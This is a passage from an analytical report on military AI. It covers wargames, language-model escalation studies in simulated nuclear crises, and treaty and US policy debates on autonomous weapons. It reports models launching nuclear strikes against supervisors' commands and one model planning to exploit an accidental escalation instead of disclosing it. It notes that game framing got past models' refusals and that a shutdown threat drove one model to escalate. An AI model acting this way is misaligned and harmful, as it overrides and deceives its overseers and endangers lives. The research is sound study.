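Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones make leaders more willing to use force, which he called a "moral hazard" in a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. His games cannot measure this because they begin after the aircraft has been shot down. To test it, researchers would have to let players decide whether to send an aircraft near a rival, give some players only drones and others only crewed aircraft, and run each game through several incidents. This would also show whether players lose patience after the third or fourth lost drone.

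More games of the usual kind might not help. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns against using games designed to simulate combat to answer political questions about deterrence and escalation, because those questions require different information. Players also know that nobody will die, which could make them more reckless than real leaders. It could also make them more restrained, because they don't feel the anger or fear that a real attack would cause.

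### Are automated nuclear threats more convincing?

The RAND players who used autonomy to show resolve were applying an old idea about nuclear threats. A threat of nuclear war is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out could be suicidal and everyone expects the leader to back down. Handing the launch to a machine makes it harder for the leader to back down. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called Perimeter, for a different purpose. If an attack had killed the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could still have sent launch orders to the surviving missiles.

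In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a threat more credible. They surveyed British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia. In one version, President Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon but would make the final decision himself. In another, he had ordered the military to turn on an automated launch system, and British and American intelligence confirmed that it was on. Other respondents read a vaguer threat. Respondents found the automated threat more credible, and it could make them more willing to back down.

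The politicians make this more persuasive than a survey of the public alone, because some of them might one day advise on such a crisis or vote on the response. But answering a questionnaire differs from deciding in a cabinet room with allies on the phone. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the experiment also removed the doubt that would matter most in practice, which is whether the automated system is on. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a leader would order the launch personally, and a 90% chance that an automated system would launch if it were on. If the rival is certain that the system is on, the rival would put the chance of a launch at 90%. If the rival thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is on, that estimate falls to about 14%.

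A leader could try to remove that doubt by letting the rival inspect the system, but the inspection might show the rival how to disable it. The automated threat is convincing only because nobody can easily stop the launch, so if the sensors mistook sunlight on clouds for an attack, there might be no duty officer with the authority to report a malfunction.

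## Do language models escalate when they advise or command?

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises, with the models acting as national leaders or as advisers. A model that readily suggests attacks to the officers it advises could influence a crisis even if people make every decision. Across these experiments, models have chosen nuclear weapons from almost never to almost every time. The same model can appear at both ends of that range, so much of the variation comes from the rules of each experiment.

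### The first simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, one model controlled eight invented nations. Elbaum and Panter later repeated part of the experiment and describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. A language model then summarised the consequences, and the nations received the summary before their next turn. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times.

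All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, sometimes with the justification that they had to deter an enemy or strike first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The scoring gave rare events great weight, because a step towards peace scored −2 and nuclear escalation scored 60. A nation therefore needed 30 peaceful steps to cancel one nuclear attack.

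GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is rewarded for the kind they prefer. This suggests that such training makes models less likely to escalate, although a single model is weak evidence.

These games had no human players for comparison, but in 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

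Later models did not clearly do better. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 test in which Xu and colleagues put 12 models, including GPT-4o and o1, in simulated settings. Models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

The best-known simulation is described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, while the other had a much larger army.

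In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal publicly stated what it intended to do, and the action was what it actually did. Both sides chose at the same time, then saw each other's choices. A model could announce a border skirmish and move nuclear weapons forward instead, but its opponent would see the mismatch and could trust it less in later turns.

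The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models did not see these numbers.

Claude and GPT-5.2 acted roughly as they had signalled in almost three-quarters of their turns, and Gemini in half. Claude kept to its signals 84% of the time for actions below 200, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The pattern probably arises partly because a more extreme action leaves more room for the signal to fall below it.

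All three models often reached the level of nuclear use, but they rarely reached full nuclear war.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Threat to destroy cities or above | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7% means one appearance. The first column overstates how often models fired a weapon, because two of the threats on Payne's list rank above tactical nuclear use. A model that made either threat would be counted even if it had fired nothing.

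The widely reported 95% figure is similarly ambiguous. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats. The paper uses it for both. Even so, Payne describes the models in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold", which fairly summarizes how they played.

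Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves, most of which were signals or threats.

### Deadlines and the last turn

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win.

GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear use much more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached that level in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the 15th and final turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", carried out a limited nuclear strike and won.

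GPT-5.2's opponents had come to expect restraint. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened just before GPT-5.2 launched an extreme nuclear attack. An army that tested its own model only in slow crises could also wrongly expect restraint from it under a deadline.

However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. In one scenario, the models read that defeat meant the destruction of their political system. In another, they read that an enemy strike was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

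A deadline in a game also differs from one in a real crisis because the opponent has no move after the last turn, so a nuclear strike on that turn cannot provoke retaliation. A government that used a nuclear weapon just before an ultimatum expired would still face the enemy's remaining missiles afterward. The deadline games show that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on circumstances, but they may exaggerate how far a real deadline would weaken it.

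### How an accident rule produced two nuclear wars

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy strike. The other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents.

Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even a warning, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. GPT-5.2 once chose a final warning, one step below full war, and another time a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below. Accidents turned both into attacks on the enemy's cities.

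Accidents happened in 86% of the games, which is unsurprising. If each nuclear-level move has a 10% chance of causing an accident, a game with 20 such moves has an 88% chance of at least one.

Claude's record of no full wars also depended partly on luck. It usually went no further than threatening to destroy cities, two steps below full war, and Payne counts ten occasions when it stopped there. If each occasion had a 10% chance of an accident, and accidents were equally likely to escalate the conflict by one, two or three steps, the chance of avoiding full war on all ten would have been only about 50%.

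The models could have explained publicly that an action was accidental, but in the private reasoning that Payne quotes, they sometimes planned to exploit the accident instead. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent must now think it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. If a real government did this, a truthful explanation of a malfunction would be harder to believe.

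### Why no model made a concession

The list included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all its forces to where they were before the crisis, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may make models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the game's rules. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded would lose ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. In one scenario, the prompt also included a warning that backing down would cause allies to defect.

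In a real crisis, a concession can end the danger, and a leader may prefer losing an island to risking a city. The game recorded the loss of the island but gave little credit for keeping the city safe. A model that refused to concede under these rules might still recommend a concession to a government that valued peace.

### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice instead of making them play a game. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation. The rest covered arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers inserted different countries and added sentences to create 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

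In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either one. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so in 23%. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

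Models that were cautious in one area were not always cautious in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of recommending no escalation (58% of answers) but also the highest rate of recommending nuclear use (1.9%).

When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Even a fairly consistent model can score this low, because one that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. At least four of the five answers agreed for 67% of prompts.

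More seriously, for 24% of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An officer who asks once will probably not see it, but if five officers each ask once, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. None would know that the others had received different advice.

**Advice varied by country.** On average, the eight models made nuclear recommendations 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. In the team's 2025 test of general foreign policy advice, by contrast, some models recommended force more readily to the United States and Britain.

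Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the difference could still be too large even if its direction is realistic, and the benchmark has no correct answers to check it against.

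The gap could mislead an American planner who used the same model for advice and for prediction. The model would usually recommend restraint to the United States, but would suggest a nuclear threat or attack about three times as often when asked to predict North Korea's next move. The planner might conclude that North Korea was much more likely to escalate, and that belief can make waiting seem dangerous.

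Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option had a smaller effect. It significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Scale AI helped to build the benchmark, and its *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the results as a ranking of which models are fit to support nuclear decisions. The benchmark has no human baseline, so the results do not show whether experts would have recommended nuclear threats more or less often.

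### Asking in Japanese

Translating a question can change a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the final round of a board game about a scarce resource, where they advised the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the other country and guarantee victory, with no chance of retaliation. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, and it never mentioned civilians.

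In one version, the model's country was already far ahead and would win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. When launching was the only way to win, Sonnet's rate hardly changed, at 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched at least 83% of the time in every version and language.

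Touchent then gave Sonnet the English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral harm and the loss of life. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check.

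Telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, although it would presumably have reasoned in English anyway. Switching its reasoning from English to Japanese then changed the rate by about as much. If an apparently irrelevant instruction can have such a large effect, an army could not rely on a translated prompt as a safeguard and would have to test the exact wording its staff use.

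### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent experiments, so differences between models cannot explain the whole range.

| Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Gain territory from a nuclear rival, without a deadline | Nuclear use or above in 1 of 6 appearances |
| The same, with a deadline | Nuclear use or above in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Recommend one of five options to a country | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
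| Win the last round against a rival that cannot retaliate | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

Repeated turns account for some of the difference. Payne counts a model if it reached the nuclear level at any point in a game, and the games lasted 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of reaching that level on each turn would reach it in about 28% of 16-turn games. To match Payne's 64–86%, the chance would have to be roughly 6–12% per turn.

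How far a game escalates also depends on the opponent. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base. The benchmark's questions have no opponent that responds, so one model's escalation cannot lead another to escalate.

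The list of options also affects the results. Payne's list splits nuclear action into ten steps, so a model can go slightly further than its opponent by moving up one step at a time. The benchmark has a single option for using nuclear weapons, whether the target is one ship or a whole country. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all five options in a small sample, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

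The goal a language model is given may have the most influence on whether it escalates. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, League and Dawson (2026) ran three versions of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In the first two, the models set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

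League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains why their first two versions differed from Payne's games. But the goal was the main change between their second and third versions, so it is the more likely cause of the nuclear use there. Touchent's instruction to win and Payne's rewards for escalation also suggest that the goal a model is given affects whether it escalates.

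Other researchers blame the training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that books on nuclear strategy contain much more about making threats than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep their doubts private. According to The Decoder, Schneider, who worked on the 2024 simulations, told Politico it was almost as if AI "understands escalation, but not de-escalation", and made a similar suggestion about the cause.

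This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training text lies behind both GPT-5.2's restraint in the benchmark and its launches in the board game. The text may give models many arguments for escalation, which they use when the task rewards escalating. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, however, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

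### Can users make a model more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that simple changes can make models much less likely to escalate. They repeated the neutral version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running each variation ten times.

Asking the model playing each nation to write down ways to de-escalate before choosing its actions added fewer than 50 words to the prompt and cut the average escalation score by 57%. It also reduced the number of nuclear actions across ten games from about six to none. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%, while adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

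The other change was to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48%.

Lowering a model's temperature makes its likely choices more likely and its unlikely ones rarer. For a single choice between two options, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. A 10% chance of choosing to strike would fall to about 1%, while an 80% chance would rise to 94%. A lower temperature therefore reduces escalation when it is rare, as it was in this game, but increases it when it is the model's usual answer. It also makes repeated answers agree more often, which could give an officer false confidence in bad advice.

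Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, and using a model with little safety training made the test harder. But their games began without a crisis, and the researchers did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. GPT-5.2 was also restrained in Payne's games without a deadline, and rivals took advantage of it until it lost. Nobody has shown that a sentence about de-escalation would still work when a model is losing and time is running out.

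If a user can make a model more cautious with 50 words, a commander who wants aggressive options can probably make it less cautious the same way.

### Playing a game or advising a government

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives reasons to expect that people will keep control of these decisions: there is little data to train a model on, and an enemy could manipulate the model by feeding it false information.

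Panda and Reddie's more basic objection is that war games exist to study how people think under pressure. In their view, a game with only AI players shows how models behave in games but is little help in understanding a crisis that people control. League and Dawson reply that the behaviour of AI also deserves study, because people and AI may make future decisions together.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat Payne's percentages as a forecast of nuclear war, but a weaker reason to ignore the experiments, because models may not distinguish games from reality as clearly as their users do. Touchent found that several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons but answered when the same decision was a move in a game. An impatient officer could get around a refusal the same way during a real crisis. The cyber intrusions of 2026 also happened partly because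 models treated real networks as a simulation.

War games can influence policy too. If planners use language models to play the enemy and the models escalate too readily, the planners may prepare for a more aggressive enemy than the real one. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no war game using language models should inform military planning without a documented case that it is safe. The paper also warns that models can cause escalation when they decide the results of each move. This could have affected the 2024 simulations, where a language model described the consequences of moves, but not Payne's, which used fixed formulas.

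These experiments also leave out the person who receives the advice. An officer might reject a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, as the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment often rejected AI recommendations to strike. But the officer might accept it if the model had left milder options out of its summary.

### Newer models

All these results apply to particular versions of each model. The Claude model in Payne's tournament was nine months old when the paper appeared, and companies have since released newer models.

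The only test of models from autumn 2026 is informal, a post on a personal blog titled *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). In its dilemma, an enemy battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the strike would kill Chinese civilians, 13 when it would kill French civilians and none when it would kill American civilians. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, and in none when it led China against the United States. It did not mention nationality as a factor in its written reasons. It appealed to proportionality or the law of war, and reached opposite conclusions from the same facts.

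Fitoussi also tested a minor naval incident in which all five models always chose diplomacy. Fitoussi then added one sentence telling the model that parliament would shut it down permanently if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other models still almost always chose diplomacy.

A blog post with a few dozen runs for most questions is weak evidence, but the gap between 27 strikes out of 32 and none is far too large to be chance. The gap suggests that newer models can still give very different advice depending on which countries are involved. The effect was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, two other models from the same company. An army that tested one of the company's models would therefore learn little about the others, and would have to repeat its tests after each update.

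## Which of these risks do existing rules reach?

The law of war covers every attack, whatever software an army uses, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, biased targeting software or AI in a crisis. The more specific limits are national policies, suppliers' contracts and political promises, which a government can usually drop without breaking international law. An army may update its targeting software every month, but governments meeting in Geneva in September 2026 failed to agree on when an update should trigger a new legal review.

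### Two more years of talks

When the parties to the CCW met again in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. According to the legal news service Jurist, the parties instead gave their group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They will not decide whether it is binding until it has been drafted.

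The seven states had wide support. Jurist reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though the campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, mentions only the first group. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party could block the proposal. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be only 28%.

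Other military powers took positions in between. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records several. Britain wanted a mandate with broad support and did not say whether the result should be binding. France said the mandate could be to negotiate, but it would work with others on something less. France and Germany have long promoted a two-part approach that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. China supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept.

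*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft mandate was weakened. At about two in the morning, it was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but The Straits Times also reports that Russia repeatedly raised objections that day.

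Something similar had happened in September, when the experts finished three years of work on a list of elements for an instrument. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua also summarised the report, and *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) adds that the deleted provisions included requirements that systems work predictably and reliably. The two countries each brought around ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate similarly complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

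In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the September text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Swiss government called November's outcome a "significant step forward". It is progress, because the experts now have to draft an instrument, but the states that objected to the word "negotiate" can also object to a binding protocol in 2028.

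Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. India and South Africa oppose moving the talks, partly because the CCW includes the major military powers. A treaty joined only by willing countries could be much stricter, but it would not bind the countries that build most autonomous weapons.

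### Is the existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that there is no convincing case for more restrictions. He also said each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

This argument has some merit. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market already breaks the law, and a government that tolerates this might ignore a new treaty too. Detailed rules can also become outdated. A treaty written in 2012 might have been based on the assumption that software could never interpret an ambiguous sentence.

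The ICRC and the UN reply that states can disagree about how the general rules apply. One army might read the duty to take precautions as allowing a loitering munition to search a valley for ten minutes, while another might allow two hours, even though civilians are much more likely to arrive during the longer search. A treaty could set a maximum search time, so that soldiers would know the limit before launch.

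Existing law also does little to limit production. If a small anti-personnel drone has some lawful use, a state may generally build a million of them, even though another government or an armed group might later use them for a massacre. The duties of distinction and proportionality apply only when someone attacks. A ban on making and selling the drones could prevent such a massacre.

The ICRC's president argues that new treaties on the law of war have saved lives even though some states stayed out, because the treaties influenced government policies and what arms companies made. The landmine treaty gives that argument mixed support. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did, and the trade in anti-personnel mines shrank greatly. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous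 weapons could lose members in the same way, since the countries most afraid of invasion would have the strongest reason to want such weapons.

### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It wants them to restrict all other autonomous weapons by target, area, duration and number of attacks, keep these weapons away from civilians, and require a person to supervise them and be able to intervene.

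Banning autonomous weapons that target people would address several risks. Nobody could lawfully use such weapons to identify people, so they could no longer misread a gesture of surrender or mistake a shepherd's cloak for a sign of hidden weapons. The ban would also cover the cheap drones that Russell fears. It would still leave some people exposed, such as the launcher crew who climb out with their hands raised, because the munition is aimed at the vehicle. It could also weaken the defence of a country with too few soldiers to hold a long front, which might want autonomous guns to stop infantry at night.

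The ban would do little about escalation. A swarm that attacks only warships would comply with it and could still start a battle between two navies. The limits on other autonomous weapons would help more. A treaty cap on the number of attacks a swarm could make without new approval would create a chance to stop escalation, even if the cap were written to protect civilians.

### What the drafts leave out

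Most treaty proposals cover only autonomous weapons. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's December draft, covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person set the target's parameters in advance. The experts changed the text before adopting it in September, but the draft definition shows which of the systems described earlier would count under it as autonomous weapons.

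| System | Who or what picks the target | Does the December definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy loitering munition | The munition finds a radar and attacks it | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun, while a sailor can stop it | Probably, unless states exempt it |
| Ukrainian drone that locks on to a vehicle | The pilot | No |
| Lavender | Software recommends a person and an officer approves | No |
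| Maven | Software recommends a site and planners approve | No |
| Language model advising a government | Officials decide | No |

The best-documented civilian deaths involving military AI, in Gaza and at Minab, therefore fall outside the draft. Negotiators have a practical reason to leave out decision-support software, which ranges from digital maps to programs that identify people to kill. A treaty covering all of it might never gain consensus.

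But drawing the line here gives armies an easy way around the rules. Suppose a treaty limits autonomous weapons to ten-minute searches away from towns. An army could add an "approve" button, give an officer 20 seconds to press it for each target, and argue that the weapon was no longer autonomous. Negotiators could close much of this gap without regulating every digital map by requiring that anyone who approves a target has the time, independent evidence and authority to refuse it.

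### American rules in 2026

In the United States, the main rule is still the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The White House ordered an update in June 2026, but the government had not published it by late September, according to 谭. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, summarises a wider June instruction to adopt AI faster. An updated directive could keep the safeguards and simplify the paperwork, or weaken both.

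The Post also found that the 2023 directive contains provisions much like those that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive but not a treaty, which helps explain why the United States would accept such provisions in one and oppose them in the other.

Congress could make the rules harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that the Senate Armed Services Committee added in June to its draft of the annual defence bill. The framework would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central file of failures, unintended behaviour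 and near misses.

The records could matter most, because they would show some of what investigators struggled to establish after Minab, such as what the software displayed to the people who approved the strike. A file of near misses would also begin to show how often the software is wrong. However, the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it assigns their testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee's text was also only a draft, which binds the Pentagon only if it becomes law.

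A supplier can also impose limits through its contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. They ended the relationship and labelled the company a supply chain risk.

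Both sides had a serious argument. In the Pentagon's favor, voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander cannot stop in the middle of a battle to ask a supplier how it interprets a clause. In Anthropic's favor, a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails, and an engine maker could reasonably refuse to approve its engine for a use it had not tested. But the contract was a weak safeguard for civilians because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Anthropic's restriction also did not cover decision support, so it did not prevent planners from using Claude inside Maven during the bombing of Iran.

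### Does any rule require error rates by group?

The main legal check on a weapon before its use is Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates in March that these reviews are a legal duty. The United States and Israel are not parties, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

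Article 36 does not mention bias or prescribe any test. A careful reviewer could ask how often the software flags civilians in each district and refuse approval if the developer had only an average. If a reviewer accepted the average instead, outsiders would seldom find out, because states do not have to publish their reviews. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

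The December draft mentioned bias directly. Under it, states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets, and should do the same for automation bias. In the earlier example of two districts, a developer might add a few hundred recordings of the southern dialect, cut the southern false-positive rate from 8% to 7%, and say it had mitigated the bias as much as possible. The word "unintended" also excludes deliberate targeting rules, as does SIPRI's later definition.

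The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI are about as general. They commit the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". None of these texts requires a developer to report error rates by group.

A purchasing contract could require testing for bias without a treaty. An army could refuse to pay until the supplier reported, for each region and main language group, how many known civilians it tested and how many the software flagged. It could demand the same figures after each significant update. These figures would not settle which fairness measure matters most or reveal groups that nobody had listed. But commanders would find it difficult to claim later that they did not know the software flagged 2% of civilians in one group and 8% in another.

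The UN talks have not produced agreement on reviewing software updates, which is a bad sign. The December draft called for states to review any modification that significantly changed how a weapon identifies and selects targets. France listed this among the elements missing from the version the experts adopted. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to review modifications. Until governments agree, a commander may learn little from an earlier review about the updated software in use.

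### Promises about nuclear weapons

The clearest promises about escalation concern nuclear launches. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control such decisions. The Senate committee's framework would write part of these commitments into American law by banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

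These promises are worthwhile because they rule out a fully automatic launch system, and governments lose little by making them. But most of the ways described earlier that a nuclear war could start involve a human decision. A president who ordered retaliation because software mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles would still be keeping the promise. The promises also don't cover software that tracks an enemy's launchers, which can make waiting look more dangerous. The Senate framework omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

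China and the United States went somewhat further in 2026, at least in their officials' statements. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement included this agreement.

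An unwritten promise about all military decisions is hard to apply. For example, it is unclear whether a sailor who switches Phalanx to automatic mode is "involved" in each shot. The incident channel is more practical because an official could use it within minutes of a malfunction. It would work better if the two governments agreed beforehand what the owner of a faulty drone must do, such as ground similar drones and share the recorded sensor data.

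### Rules for what others can see

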